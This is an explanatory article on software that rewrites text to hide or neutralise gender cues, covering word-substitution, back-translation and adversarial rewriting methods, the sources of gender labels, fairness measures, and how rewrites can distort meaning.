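# Rewriting text to hide or neutralise gender

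## What signals gender in a text, and what does it mean to remove it?

Gender rewriting is the use of software to reword a text so that it no longer shows someone's gender but keeps its meaning. That person may be the author, such as someone who posts reviews under a neutral screen name, or someone the text describes, such as a job candidate in a short biography. Gender rewriting is a fairly new topic in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. Reddy and Knight (2016), in *Obfuscating Gender in Social Media Writing*, knew of no earlier method that automatically reworded a text to mislead a gender-predicting program while keeping the meaning. Their program replaced single words. Later programs rework whole sentences, and some use a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text that can follow written instructions.

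### Whose gender, and what kind of cue

A gender cue is anything in a text from which a reader or a program can infer someone's gender. An explicit cue is a word that states gender, such as "she", "mother" or "fireman". An implicit cue is wording, topic or style that merely goes with one gender more often than the other. Either kind can point to the author or to the person described, which gives four cases:

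| | Explicit cue | Implicit cue |
|---|---|---|
| **Author** | "As a mother of two, I found the stairs difficult." | "OMG I'm sooooo excited!!!" |
| **Person described** | "She graduated from Lehigh University, with honours in 1998." | "Dr Lee is gentle and affectionate with patients." |

The excited tweet is Reddy and Knight's example. They write that most programs would attribute it to a woman because of the "omg", the stretched vowel and the row of exclamation marks. The cue is implicit because plenty of men write like that too. The sentence about Dr Lee relies on the stereotype that people expect women to be emotional, affectionate and gentle, and men to be confident, decisive and ambitious. *GenWriter* (Soundararajan and Delany, 2025) takes this stereotype from research on job advertisements.

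Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, also consider the gender of the person spoken to. "Hey, John, I'm Jane!" contains cues to the gender of both the addressee and the speaker. They also expect the roles to interact. "My husband", for example, states that the person described is a man and suggests that the author is a woman. In Reddy and Knight's restaurant and shop reviews, "hubby" and "boyfriend" are among the words most typical of female authors, and "wifey" and "girlfriend" are among those most typical of male authors. A program that aims to hide an author's gender may therefore have to reword what the author says about other people.

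Implicit cues carry a lot of information about gender. Dinan and colleagues trained a gender classifier to label Wikipedia text as masculine, feminine or neutral according to its subject. With the full text, it averaged 81.8% accuracy across the three classes. When they masked names and a list of explicitly gendered words, then retrained it, accuracy fell only to 73.3%, compared with 33% for random guessing. Some of the remaining cues may have been explicit words missing from the list, but many were probably ordinary vocabulary. To find such vocabulary, the researchers divided each word's frequency in biographies of one gender by its overall frequency. "Presiding" and "oversee" were typical of men's biographies, and "danced" and "romantically" of women's.

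Lists of single words also miss cues that depend on nearby words. "Bag" is an insult for an elderly woman only after "old", and "cup" suggests a man only near "wear".

### Hiding, neutralising and swapping

Take the sentence "She is a devoted mother and a gentle, caring surgeon."

Gender neutralisation replaces gendered expressions with ones that fit anybody, as in "They are a devoted parent and a gentle, caring surgeon." This removes the explicit cues, but "gentle" and "caring" remain, and a reader who had to guess would probably still guess that the surgeon is a woman.

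Swapping replaces the expressions with those of the other gender, as in "He is a devoted father and a gentle, caring surgeon." The text is as gendered as before, so swapping is a poor way to hide the implicit cues but a good way to test a program. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built programs that predict a person's occupation from an online biography, then removed first names and exchanged "he" for "she", "his" for "her" and so on. The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of the biographies with their simplest program and for 12.2% with another. They note that the swap shows what the program would predict if the same biography had carried the other gender's words, but not what it would predict if the person had been of the other gender, because the rest of the biography might then have read differently too.

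Gender obfuscation, or hiding, makes gender hard to infer or leads the reader to infer it wrongly. In the surgeon example, this means removing the implicit cues as well: "The surgeon has children and looks after patients well." This version loses some meaning, because "devoted" conveyed more than "has children" does. Meaning preservation is the degree to which a rewrite keeps the meaning of the original, and hiding gender usually makes this harder than neutralising it does.

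The "infers it wrongly" half of the definition matters in practice. Reddy and Knight rewrite their excited tweet as "dude I'm so stoked", which is no more neutral than the original; it just points the other way. In their set-up the user picks the gender that the program should predict. One user may want to pass as a man consistently, another may want half of their posts to look male and half female, and a third may even want to amplify their actual gender so that programs get it right. (Reddy and Knight call all of this obfuscation. Amplifying is the odd one out, since it hides nothing.)

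### What the rewriting is for

Privacy is the most obvious goal. Reddy and Knight cite a 2015 experiment in which Google showed fewer advertisements for high-paying jobs to users it had profiled as female. They also mention people under authoritarian governments who need anonymity for their safety, and women who try to pass as men on online forums to avoid harassment.

A separate goal is to keep gender from affecting decisions when someone, often an employer, uses software to sort people. Cleaning training data addresses the same concern at an earlier stage, because a program that learns from texts describing male and female surgeons differently may learn that difference. Inclusive wording is for the reader, and uses job titles that cover both women and men, such as "firefighter" instead of "fireman".

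A rewrite can meet one of these goals and fail another. "They are a devoted parent and a gentle, caring surgeon" would satisfy most guides to inclusive writing but does little to hide a candidate's gender. Rewriting a message as "Dude I'm so stoked" may hide its author's gender, although editors would not consider the wording inclusive.

In *GenWriter*, Soundararajan and Delany rewrite the implicit gender cues in nurses' and surgeons' biographies but deliberately leave the explicit ones, because a biography often needs its names and pronouns. In one rewritten sentence, patients "rated her highly", so any reader can tell that the surgeon is a woman. This doesn't matter for training an occupation classifier to make less biased predictions, which is what the rewritten biographies are for. But the method would not hide a candidate's gender from a recruiter.

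A method meant to hide the author's gender can also leave the gender of the person described visible. Round-trip translation, in which a program translates a text into another language and back, tends to even out style. *The Effect of Round-Trip Translation on Fairness in Sentiment Analysis* (Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard, 2021) uses it to try to make a program that rates reviews as positive or negative work about equally well for male and female reviewers. In its toy example, "Sally is a whiz at math" becomes "Sally is a math expert" after translation into Spanish and back. The author's slang is gone, but the name still marks Sally as female, and the Spanish version even adds a feminine ending to the word for "expert".

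### Classifiers and the data behind them

To build a simple gender classifier, researchers collect many texts whose authors or subjects they have labelled as male or female, and turn each text into a list of word counts. A program then gives every word a weight, positive for one gender and negative for the other, so that the weighted sums match the labels as well as possible. To classify a new text, the program adds up the weights of its words and reports the gender that matches the sign of the total. Reddy and Knight used a classifier of this type. Research on rewriting uses a classifier as the system a rewrite is meant to mislead, as a test of whether the text still signals gender, or sometimes as both.

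Style transfer is automatic rewriting that changes how a text is written but keeps what it says. The easiest way to train a program to do this is with parallel data, pairs of sentences that have the same meaning in two styles, such as "Each pupil must bring his book" and "Each pupil must bring their book". Such pairs are easy to make for pronouns. Soundararajan and Delany describe a collection that Sun and colleagues made in 2021 by applying rules to sentences from Wikipedia.

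No rule converts a woman's writing style into a man's, and hardly anybody writes the same restaurant review twice, once as a woman and once as a man. A few people have commissioned paired texts (Dinan and colleagues mention PASTEL, a parallel collection from 2019), but researchers mostly have to use non-parallel data, such as a set of reviews by women and another by men, with no matching sentences between them.

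### The true positive rate gap

When the goal is fair decisions, the usual yardstick is whether a program serves men and women equally well. De-Arteaga and colleagues measure this occupation by occupation. Write $Y$ for a person's real occupation, $\hat{Y}$ for the one that the program predicts and $G$ for gender. The true positive rate for gender $g$ and occupation $y$ is the share of people of that gender in that occupation whom the program labels correctly:

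$$\text{TPR}_{g,y} = P(\hat{Y}=y \mid G=g,\ Y=y)$$

The true positive rate gap is the difference between the two rates:

$$\text{Gap}_y = \text{TPR}_{\text{men},y} - \text{TPR}_{\text{women},y}$$

De-Arteaga and colleagues' simplest program recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, a gap of 16.5 percentage points. In occupations where women are the majority, it tended to recognise a larger share of the women than of the men. (De-Arteaga and colleagues define the gap for either gender and plot it as women minus men, so their signs are the reverse of those used here.)

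A gap like that makes an existing imbalance worse. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. Out of 1,000 such surgeons, the program would find about 80 of the 146 women and 606 of the 854 men. A recruiter who relied on it would see a pool that was 11.6% women. If that pool then supplied the data for the next program, women's share would fall again.

A gap of zero means only that the program makes this kind of mistake equally often for both groups. A program that recognised nobody would also have a gap of zero. The measure relies on the gender labels being correct, too.

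### Where the labels come from

Every classifier and every measured gender gap in this field depends on someone having labelled each text as written by a man or a woman. For the best-known collections, these labels rarely came from simply asking the writers.

Twitter and the review site Yelp didn't require users to state a gender, so Reddy and Knight inferred it from first names. They looked up each user's name in the US Social Security Administration's list of baby names from 1990. If more than 80% of the babies with that name were of one gender, they assigned the user that gender. They discarded users whose names were more evenly split or missing from the list. They also removed surplus users at random to get equal numbers of men and women, which left 945,951 Twitter users and 432,983 Yelp users.

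The 80% rule mislabels some people and excludes others. If 81% of people with a name are female, the rule labels all of them female, including the 19% who are not. If the share is just below 80%, it drops everyone with that name. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, use the example of Leslie. If 77% of Leslies are women, a tool that always picks the likelier gender mislabels the other 23%, while the 80% rule drops every Leslie. Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, point out that going with the majority produces systematic error, while dropping unclear names produces selection bias because the people who remain differ from those removed.

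Lockhart and colleagues compared gender labels inferred from names with what 19,924 social scientists said about themselves. The most popular tool, genderize.io, was wrong for 4.6% of them overall, but 3.5 times as often for women as for men. It mislabelled 43% of Chinese women, compared with 13% of Chinese men, and every non-binary person. Errors are very likely uneven for Twitter users labelled with a baby-name list too, but these exact figures don't carry over to them because they describe one tool and one group of academics.

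In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) ran 10,000 Chinese given names in Latin letters through several tools. One tool, which uses the same US Social Security records as the 80% rule, labelled 3.8% of the names and dropped the rest. Pipal and colleagues chose many ambiguous names on purpose, so the figure for ordinary Chinese users would be somewhat different, but a US baby-name list must still leave most of them unlabelled.

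Leaving people unlabelled can distort a result even when the remaining labels are good. In a second test, Pipal and colleagues asked a language model to label voters in North Carolina by race. It left many older Black voters unlabelled, which is partly why its labels overstated the age difference between White and Black voters by 6.0 years. The true difference was 4.3 years.

The year is a smaller problem. Gautam and colleagues note that the gender associated with a name can change over time. Reddy and Knight's tweets date from 2013, when someone born in 1990 was about 23, so 1990 suits a young user base fairly well but its older members less well.

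Self-reported labels ought to be better, and the standard example is Trustpilot, a site where customers review companies. Its users could give their gender in a public profile, but many did not. Johannsen, Hovy and Søgaard (2015), in *Cross-lingual syntactic variation over age and gender*, filled the gaps from first names. If a name occurred at least three times in a language and 95% of its labelled bearers had one gender, they assigned that gender to the others with that name. This roughly doubled the number of labels, so on average about half of the labels in that version of the data are inferred from names. The rule is stricter than Reddy and Knight's, and it is applied to each language separately, so Angel can be male in Spanish and female in English. Christiansen and colleagues, who used 149,240 Danish reviews from the collection, describe their labels as self-reported. Labels that really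 are self-reported are also biased, because they cover only people willing to fill in the field.

The third collection, BiasBios, labels the gender of the person described, whereas the Twitter, Yelp and Trustpilot labels give the gender of the writer. De-Arteaga and colleagues searched a public archive of web pages for lines that began with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. They kept the 28 most frequent occupations, which gave them 397,340 English biographies, from 118,400 of professors down to 1,406 of rappers. The first sentence gives the occupation, which the program has to predict from the rest of the biography. The gender labels come from the pronouns. Because people usually write such biographies themselves, in the third person, or leave them to someone who knows them, De-Arteaga and colleagues regard "he" or "she" as *likely* self-identified.

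That is probably the most accurate of the three methods, but nobody knows who wrote a given biography. When a surgeon's biography plays down her achievements, the modest tone is a cue from the author if she wrote it herself, but a cue about the person described if the hospital's press office wrote it, and BiasBios gives both texts the same label.

### Two genders

Nearly all of these labels are binary, mostly because their sources are. Lockhart and colleagues note that US birth records contain no non-binary babies. The Trustpilot data have only two gender values. De-Arteaga and colleagues chose a binary model and say that it erases people who do not fit it. Reddy and Knight used two genders because they wanted to defeat existing classifiers, most of which they presumed were binary.

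*A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) finds that researchers often define gender as binary, and that many studies do not explain how they assigned it. Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, found a similar problem in research on recognising gender from faces, which consistently defined gender in a way that excluded transgender people. Dinan and colleagues used more labels than most (masculine, feminine, neutral and unknown), but the test set they wrote has only masculine and feminine examples.

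In name-based data, the exclusion is worse than the missing labels alone suggest. Gautam and colleagues cite a survey in which half of the gender-nonconforming people who had changed their name chose a gender-neutral one, and the 80% rule discards such names. The data is therefore least likely to include the people who perhaps have the strongest interest in hiding or controlling gender cues.

### Topic mistaken for style

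Even with perfect gender labels, a classifier would learn whatever separates men's texts from women's, which is often their topic. Hovy (2015), in *Demographic Factors Improve Classification Performance*, found that the most common category on Trustpilot was computers and accessories among men and pets among women. The two distributions were nearly opposite over the 30 most frequent categories.

Differences in topic complicate even findings that look purely grammatical. Johannsen and colleagues report that men used numerals 32% more than women did, in all eleven language varieties that they studied, and that women used more pronouns. They also point out that reviews of computers and car lights are full of prices and model numbers, more so than reviews of pet food and clothes, so the difference in numerals may reflect what men and women reviewed rather than a male and a female style. To control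 for topic in his experiments, Hovy kept only the five most frequent categories that both groups had reviewed, with equal numbers of men's and women's reviews in each.

Reddy and Knight had the same problem with reviews of businesses such as barbers and nail salons. A review of a nail salon will contain the word "pedicure", its author is usually a woman, and no rewording can remove the word without making the review about something else. They called the attempt futile, so they removed the reviews of every business that had at least five reviews and whose reviewers were more than 80% male or female. This helped only partly, because "barbers" and "mani/pedi" were still among the most gendered words in the remaining reviews. They did not remove gendered topics from the tweets, where such topics are harder to identify. A classifier trained on such data will count "pedicure" as evidence of a female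 author however the sentence is worded, and a rewriting program can fool that classifier by replacing "pedicure" with "haircut".

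## How can replacing single words hide a writer's gender?

Most gendered words should be easier to replace than "pedicure" because they have near-synonyms. Reddy and Knight's simple program looks for such substitutes one word at a time.

Reddy and Knight assume that the user knows very little about the classifier, not even its type. But they give their program labelled texts similar to those the classifier learned from, and they assume that the classifier works from word counts. To simulate this, they split the users in each collection at random, trained the classifier on 45% of them and the rewriting program on another 45%, and tested on the remaining 10%.

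### Which words to replace

The program first scores how strongly each word goes with each gender. The score is a normalised form of pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance. For a word $w$ and a gender $y$:

$$\text{nPMI}(w,y) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(w,y)}{P(w)\,P(y)}}{-\log P(w,y)}$$

One can read $P(w)$ as the share of all words in the collection that are $w$, $P(y)$ as the share that people of gender $y$ wrote, and $P(w,y)$ as the share to which both apply. If a word has nothing to do with gender, the fraction inside the logarithm is 1 and the score is 0. Dividing by $-\log P(w,y)$ keeps the score between −1 and 1 and tones down rare words. The association of a word with the target gender $y$ is its score for that gender minus its score for the other one, $y'$:

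$$\text{Assoc}(w,y) = \text{nPMI}(w,y) - \text{nPMI}(w,y')$$

For example, suppose one word in a thousand is "omg", and women wrote half of all the words but 80% of the "omg"s. Then "omg" scores 0.066 for women and −0.108 for men, so its association with men is about −0.17. A word with the same 80/20 split that was a thousand times rarer would have an association of only −0.09.

The program keeps words that are positively associated with the target gender and tries to replace those that are negatively associated with it.

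Reddy and Knight list the words most strongly associated with each gender. On Twitter, "bro", "game" and "dude" are among the most male, and "omg", "love", "hair", "my", "you" and "me" are among the most female. Few writers would expect the last three to reveal their gender, and they are hard to replace.

### Which word to use instead

A substitute has to mean roughly the same as the original word and play the same grammatical role. To measure this, the program represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers, learned so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way.

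The substitutes found for a word depend heavily on what counts as its surroundings. When Reddy and Knight used the five words on either side, the words most similar to "eating" were "eat" and "stomachs", neither of which can replace it in a sentence. Using only one word on either side gave words like "staying", which fits the grammar but has little to do with food. They settled on grammatical relations, such as which noun is the object of which verb, and this gave "devouring" and "consuming". They learned the word vectors from 2.2 million Yelp reviews and 280 million tweets because existing paraphrase databases lacked much of the slang and many of the misspellings most typical of one gender.

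A word $v$ becomes a candidate to replace $w$ if it passes two tests:

$$\text{SynSem}(w,v) > \tau \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Assoc}(v,y) > \text{Assoc}(w,y)$$

SynSem is the similarity just described, and $\tau$ is a threshold that Reddy and Knight set by hand. A candidate passes the second test if it is more typical of the target gender than the original word. If no candidate passes both tests, the original word stays.

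To choose between several candidates, the program looks at the context $C$, which is the two words before $w$ and the two after it:

$$\text{Subst}(v,w,C) = \frac{\text{SynSem}(v,w) + \sum_{c \in C} \text{Sem}(v,c)}{|C|+1}$$

Sem is a second similarity measure, based on ordinary neighbouring words. In the middle of a sentence, $C$ contains four words, so a candidate's similarity to the original word makes up one fifth of this average, and its fit with the neighbours makes up four fifths. Preserving the original meaning therefore depends mostly on the threshold $\tau$.

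A program could make "OMG I'm sooooo excited!!!" read as male by replacing words one at a time. "Omg" is negatively associated with men, so the program replaces it with a similar word that men use more, such as "dude". "Sooooo" becomes "so". For "excited" there may be several candidates, such as "stoked" and "pumped", and the program picks the one that best fits the surrounding words. It replaces the exclamation marks with a full stop. It keeps "I'm", either because the word isn't typical of women or because nothing similar enough exists. The result is "dude I'm so stoked."

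That tweet is only an illustration, but the program produced a very similar one. It changed "I'm so excited about tomorrow" to "I'm so pumped about tommorrow", and the classifier's prediction changed from female to male. The program misspelt "tomorrow" because the misspelt form is a gendered word in these tweets.

### How many words have to change

A lower threshold lets in more candidates, so the program changes more words and fools the classifier more often. The table shows the results when every user in the test wanted to pass as the opposite gender.

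| Threshold $\tau$ | Yelp: words changed | Yelp: texts that pass | Twitter: words changed | Twitter: texts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0% | 25.28% | 0% | 30.33% |
| 0.9 | 0.61% | 61.19% | 2.61% | 37.93% |
| 0.8 | 4.62% | 65.27% | 5.94% | 51.58% |
| 0.5 | 12.74% | 91.87% | 15.23% | 77.82% |

The classifier gets the writer's gender wrong for about a quarter of the Yelp texts before any rewriting. When the program changes 4.62% of the words, or about one in 22, the classifier is wrong for nearly two thirds of the texts. The program has to change one word in eight to raise that share to 91.87%. Reddy and Knight consider 0.8 a good compromise.

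The Yelp result at the 0.9 threshold is odd. Changing six words in a thousand raises the pass rate by 36 percentage points, but changing seven times as many adds only four more. When users wanted to amplify their actual gender, the same threshold raised accuracy by less than two points. Reddy and Knight don't comment on the jump, but a few very heavily weighted words, such as "wife" and "husband", may account for it, or there may be a misprint.

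On Twitter, the compromise setting fools the classifier only about half the time. That is poor for a user who wants to pass as a man, but close to ideal for one who only wants to make the classifier's guesses worthless.

### Buddies and paninis

Some of the substitutions are very good. Changing "Took my friend here" to "Took my buddy here" was enough to switch the predicted gender from female to male. Another substitution changed a man's description of food from "outstanding" to "amazing". Replacing adjectives, adverbs, slang, punctuation and variant spellings generally preserved the meaning.

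Other replacements are poor because they change the meaning or break the grammar. "I like burgers a lot" became "I like paninis a lot", people from Lafayette on Twitter became people from Plano on Tumblr, a restaurant's server became a salesperson, and "I was impressed" became "I is impressed". All of these changed the prediction in the desired direction, so they count towards the pass rates in the table.

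The errors come from how the program measures similarity. People order burgers and paninis in the same restaurants and write about them in the same kinds of sentence, so the two words get similar vectors, even though swapping them changes what a review is about. Reddy and Knight say a major shortcoming of the program is that it does not separate words that carry a sentence's content from words that only colour it. They suggest restricting substitutions to adjectives, adverbs, punctuation and the like, which would have prevented the burger error but also left many of the most gendered words in place.

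Nobody knows how common the bad substitutions are, because Reddy and Knight ran no human evaluation. They labelled a handful of examples as similar in meaning or not, called their own look through the output perfunctory, and left proper judgments to future work. The 65% and 92% are therefore the shares of texts that fooled the classifier, including an unknown fraction that no longer mean what their writers meant.

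### Unfamiliar classifiers

The test was also fairly easy. The classifier was trained on the other half of the same collection, and it counted words in exactly the way the program was designed for. A company that profiles its users would probably have different data and a different kind of classifier.

In *Adversarial Stylometry in the Wild*, Emmery and colleagues (2021) studied the harder case, in which the user has access to neither the classifier nor its data. The user can instead train a stand-in classifier on other text, rewrite their own text until the stand-in misidentifies the writer's gender, and hope that the real classifier makes the same mistake. Researchers call this carry-over between classifiers transferability. Emmery and colleagues extended an existing word-replacement method with a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models.

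Their rewrites pushed the target classifiers' performance below chance, even though the stand-in classifier was trained on a weakly labelled collection, where a rough automatic rule had assigned the labels. The more successful rewrites were also harder for human readers to spot, though not impossible. This answers the most obvious doubt about Reddy and Knight's results, since it shows that a substitution program can work without inside knowledge of the classifier it targets.

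However, a classifier that is wrong most of the time can still reveal a writer's gender, because someone who suspects rewriting can reverse its answers. In *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026) did something similar with medical case descriptions in which they had swapped the words stating the patient's sex. A language model gave the true sex an average probability of 25%, which rose to 77% when they told it about the swap.

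### Two helper models

Reddy and Knight's program protects meaning only through word similarity. Faustini, Tonni and colleagues (2025), in *IDT*, add a second safeguard. The user names a task for which the text must stay useful, and the program leaves alone the words that matter for that task. For product reviews on Trustpilot, the task is to tell whether the review is bad, mixed or good. (IDT stands for Interpretable Dual-Task.)

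The program relies on two helper models, one trained to predict the author's gender and one to predict the rating. For each review, it goes through these steps:

1. An attribution method estimates how much each word pushed each helper model towards its answer.
2. The program picks out the words that mattered for gender and drops any that also mattered for the rating.
3. For each remaining word, it looks up the most similar words, again by comparing vectors.
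4. It tries out random combinations of replacements, first changing one word, then two, and so on. It rejects any replacement that alters the sequence of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech.
5. Of the versions this produces, it keeps the one that misleads the gender helper most confidently.

Only then does the rewritten review go to the target classifiers, which Faustini and colleagues trained on separate data. Write $f_p$ for the target's gender prediction, $f_u$ for its rating prediction, $x$ for the original and $x'$ for the rewrite. The rewrite is a success if

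$$f_p(x') \neq f_p(x) \quad \text{and} \quad f_u(x') = f_u(x)$$

IDT's rewrites of Trustpilot reviews succeeded in hiding the author's gender 45.4% of the time and preserved the rating 99.9% of the time. ChatGPT (the small GPT-4o mini model), prompted to change the author's apparent gender and keep the sentiment, succeeded 16.8% of the time. Adversarial round-trip translation, which trains the translator to mislead a gender classifier, succeeded 12.1% of the time.

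The rating helper contributes very little. When Faustini and colleagues switched it off, the success rate fell only to 43.1%, and 99.6% of the ratings survived. Most words that signal gender in a review don't signal whether the customer was happy, so the ratings needed little protection. The second helper did much more on lines from Shakespeare, where the task was to disguise whether a line was in old or modern style while still showing which of 17 plays it came from. Without it, the success rate fell from 68% to 55%.

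The 45.4% is a share of only the reviews that IDT rewrote. The target classifiers had correctly predicted both gender and rating for 3,509 of the test reviews, but IDT's strict conditions meant it produced a rewrite for only 922 of them. The last column below converts the published figures into shares of all 3,509. TextFooler and BAE are earlier word-substitution programs built to mislead a single classifier, with no second task to protect.

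| Method | Rewrites produced | Success, as a share of rewrites | Success, as a share of all 3,509 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDT | 922 | 45.4% | 12% |
| TextFooler | 3,116 | 32.3% | 29% |
| BAE | 1,959 | 32.2% | 18% |
| Adversarial round-trip translation | 3,501 | 12.1% | 12% |

Faustini and colleagues give no count for ChatGPT. If it rewrote every review, its 16.8% would be about 590 reviews, compared with about 419 for IDT. The third column is the relevant measure for someone who posts only the reviews that IDT manages to rewrite, and IDT is clearly ahead there. Someone who wants to protect everything they post would do better with TextFooler.

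The task and the prompt also partly explain ChatGPT's low score. It had one short instruction and no feedback from a classifier. When the task was instead to disguise the native language of English learners in their essays, ChatGPT succeeded 80% of the time and IDT 45%, though ChatGPT did so by rewriting the essays much more heavily.

### A different opponent

In the main experiment, the helpers and targets were all small versions of RoBERTa, a language model that researchers often adapt for classification. When Faustini and colleagues used a small GPT-2 as the target instead, IDT's success rate on Trustpilot gender fell from 45.4% to 26.2%, leaving it level with BAE (26.4%) and just ahead of TextFooler (24.2%). Much of IDT's original advantage seems to have come from using helpers with the same architecture as the target. These results are less encouraging about transferability than those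 of Emmery and colleagues, although the two sets of experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

Faustini and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to guess the author's gender from IDT's rewrites. It was right for 58.5% of them, compared with 67.4% of the original test reviews. The real drop is probably larger, because the rewrites all come from reviews that the target classifier had labelled correctly, which tend to be easier. Faustini and colleagues conclude that IDT hides gender from ChatGPT, but 58.5% is still better than chance, and the model they used, GPT-4o mini, is far weaker than current ones. It was not the most accurate model available even then. Gemma, a small open model with no special training for the task, identified the author's gender in 75.9% of the original reviews, compared with 73.0% for the RoBERTa classifier that IDT was designed to fool. Faustini and colleagues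 did not test Gemma on the rewrites.

### When "my sister" becomes "my wife"

Unlike Reddy and Knight, Faustini and colleagues asked people to assess the rewritten text. Three paid annotators read each sentence. They correctly judged whether a Trustpilot review was good or bad for 100% of the originals, 96.1% of the versions rewritten with IDT, 96.9% with TextFooler and 92.1% with adversarial round-trip translation. The sample included only reviews that every method had rewritten successfully, so these reviews may be easier than average.

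On a 1-to-5 scale for grammar and fluency, where 4 means one or two minor errors, IDT's rewrites scored 3.80 and the original reviews scored 4.16. Adversarial round-trip translation scored 4.26, higher than the originals, probably because translating a hasty review tends to correct its mistakes. Replacing single words leaves those mistakes in and adds new ones.

Nobody asked the annotators whether a rewrite meant the same as its original, and one of Faustini and colleagues' examples shows why that matters. A customer wrote that the flowers her sister received "were in lovely condition". IDT changed "my sister" to "my wife" and "lovely" to "lush". The target classifier had predicted with 97% confidence that the author was a woman, and it now predicted with 99% confidence that the author was a man. The rewrite is grammatical, an annotator would easily have recognised it as a positive review,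 and it counts as a success by the definition above. But it now says the flowers went to the customer's wife, when they went to her sister.

A program can make this kind of change without a bug. "Wife" points to a male author, much as "wifey" does on Yelp, so it is one of the most effective words a program can insert to make a text seem male. Reddy and Knight's program made the opposite change, turning "My wife and I can't wait to go back" into "My husband and I can't wait to go back!" They rated the meaning as "somewhat" similar. Another of IDT's successes replaced "my cats" with "my dudes" in a customer's comment about ordering items for them.

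TextBugger, another substitution program, called the person who got the flowers "my sibling", which is true and fits a sister or a brother. It also described the flowers' condition as "ravishing". ChatGPT was told to change the author's apparent gender, but it changed the gender of the person who got the flowers, writing "my brother" and replacing "she said" with "he mentioned".

A near-synonym leaves the facts alone, but then it often leaves the clue as well. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, asked 240 people in the United States to reword short texts so that a language model could no longer infer a given attribute, which might be the writer's sex, age, occupation or relationship status. In a sample of 124 rewrites, the most common strategy was to paraphrase or replace words without altering the facts, and it was also the least effective, working 37% of the time. Replacing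 a detail with something more general worked 67% of the time, and deleting it 63%. (The sample deliberately included many successful rewrites. Over the whole study only 28% worked.)

Even a more general word can leave clues about the writer. When an automatic tool replaced "my wife" with "a family member" in a comment about travel photographs, a language model still inferred that the writer was married, on the grounds that someone with a family is probably at an age when marriage is common.

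## How can whole sentences be restyled without paired examples?

Replacing words one at a time leaves a sentence's structure unchanged. Programs that restyle whole sentences can shorten, reorder and rephrase them, and most borrow the design of machine translation. An encoder turns the sentence into lists of numbers, and a decoder writes a new sentence from them, word by word. Translation programs learn from parallel data, comparing their output with a human translation of the same sentence, but hardly any such pairs exist for men's and women's writing.

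A gender classifier can be used to test whether a rewritten sentence sounds like a man wrote it. Checking whether the sentence has kept its meaning is harder without a reference rewrite to compare it with. The methods below differ largely in what they use in place of that reference.

### Through French and back

*Style Transfer Through Back-Translation* (Prabhumoye, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2018) restyles English sentences by first translating them into French. The method relies on an earlier finding by Rabinovich and colleagues that human and machine translation both blur an author's traits. In training, the program translates a woman's sentence into French, encodes the French, and teaches a "female" decoder to reproduce the English original. A "male" decoder learns in the same way from men's sentences. Each English sentence is thus paired with its own French translation instead of a restyled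 version. To restyle a woman's sentence, the program translates and encodes it as before, but gives the result to the male decoder.

Training consists of lowering a number called the loss, which here has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(x \mid z) \;-\; \lambda_c \log q(s \mid \hat{x})$$

The first part is small if the decoder, given the encoded French $z$, assigns a high probability to the original sentence $x$. The second is small if a classifier attributes the decoder's output $\hat{x}$ to the intended gender $s$. The weight $\lambda_c$ balances the two. (A classifier can't send graded feedback through a finished choice of word, so during training the decoder gives it a weighted blend of candidate words instead.)

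Prabhumoye and colleagues split Reddy and Knight's Yelp reviews into sentences and kept only those at least 70% likely to come from one gender. A separate classifier attributed 57% of the rewritten sentences to the target gender. The classifier was 82% accurate, so it would have attributed roughly 18% of the original sentences to that gender by mistake. An earlier program by Shen and colleagues scored slightly higher, at 60%, but eleven human judges preferred Prabhumoye's translation through French for preserving meaning in 43% of comparisons and Shen's program in only 15%. They had no preference in the rest.

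The judges were told to ignore changes to food items, which was lenient. "My wife ordered country fried steak and eggs" became "my husband ordered the chicken salad and the fries". The female decoder had learned to write only from women's reviews, so it probably filled in a meal and a spouse typical of them. But "would i discourage someone else from going?" became "i wouldn't go back!", a looser rewording than any word-by-word program could produce.

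The review *Text Style Transfer* (2020) doubts that the encoded French is free of style. *Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2019) supports this doubt. It found that translating Yelp sentences into French and back, with no further treatment, lowered a gender classifier's accuracy only from 77.5% to 72.5%. Most of the restyling must therefore come from the decoders. A follow-up, *Style Transfer Through Multilingual and Feedback-Based Back-Translation* (2018), used several languages and extra feedback during training, and reported considerably higher transfer accuracy.

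### Training a rewriter against a classifier

*A4NT* (Shetty, Schiele and Fritz, 2017) trains a rewriter and a gender classifier in turns, without using translation. The classifier learns to tell real sentences by men from the rewriter's imitations, and the rewriter learns to produce imitations that the classifier classifies as real. Researchers call this arrangement a generative adversarial network.

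A rewriter trained only to fool the classifier could ignore its input and print any typically male sentence. Shetty and colleagues therefore combined three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = w_{\text{style}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{style}} + w_{\text{sem}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{sem}} + w_{\text{lang}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{lang}}$$

For an original sentence $s$, its rewrite $\tilde{s}$ and the target gender $y$, these are

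$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{style}} = -\log p(y \mid \tilde{s}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{sem}} = -\log P(s \mid \tilde{s}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{lang}} = -\log M_y(\tilde{s})$$

- The style loss is low when the classifier attributes the rewrite to the target gender.
- The semantic loss is low when a second rewriter, working in the opposite direction, could recover the original from the rewrite. If the rewrite has lost information, the original is hard to recover.
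- The language loss is low when $M_y$, a language model trained on text by the target group, finds the rewrite probable, which discourages broken grammar.

The semantic loss doesn't penalise false statements introduced by a consistent swap. If the rewriter always turns "husband" into "wife", for example, the opposite rewriter can learn to turn "wife" back into "husband".

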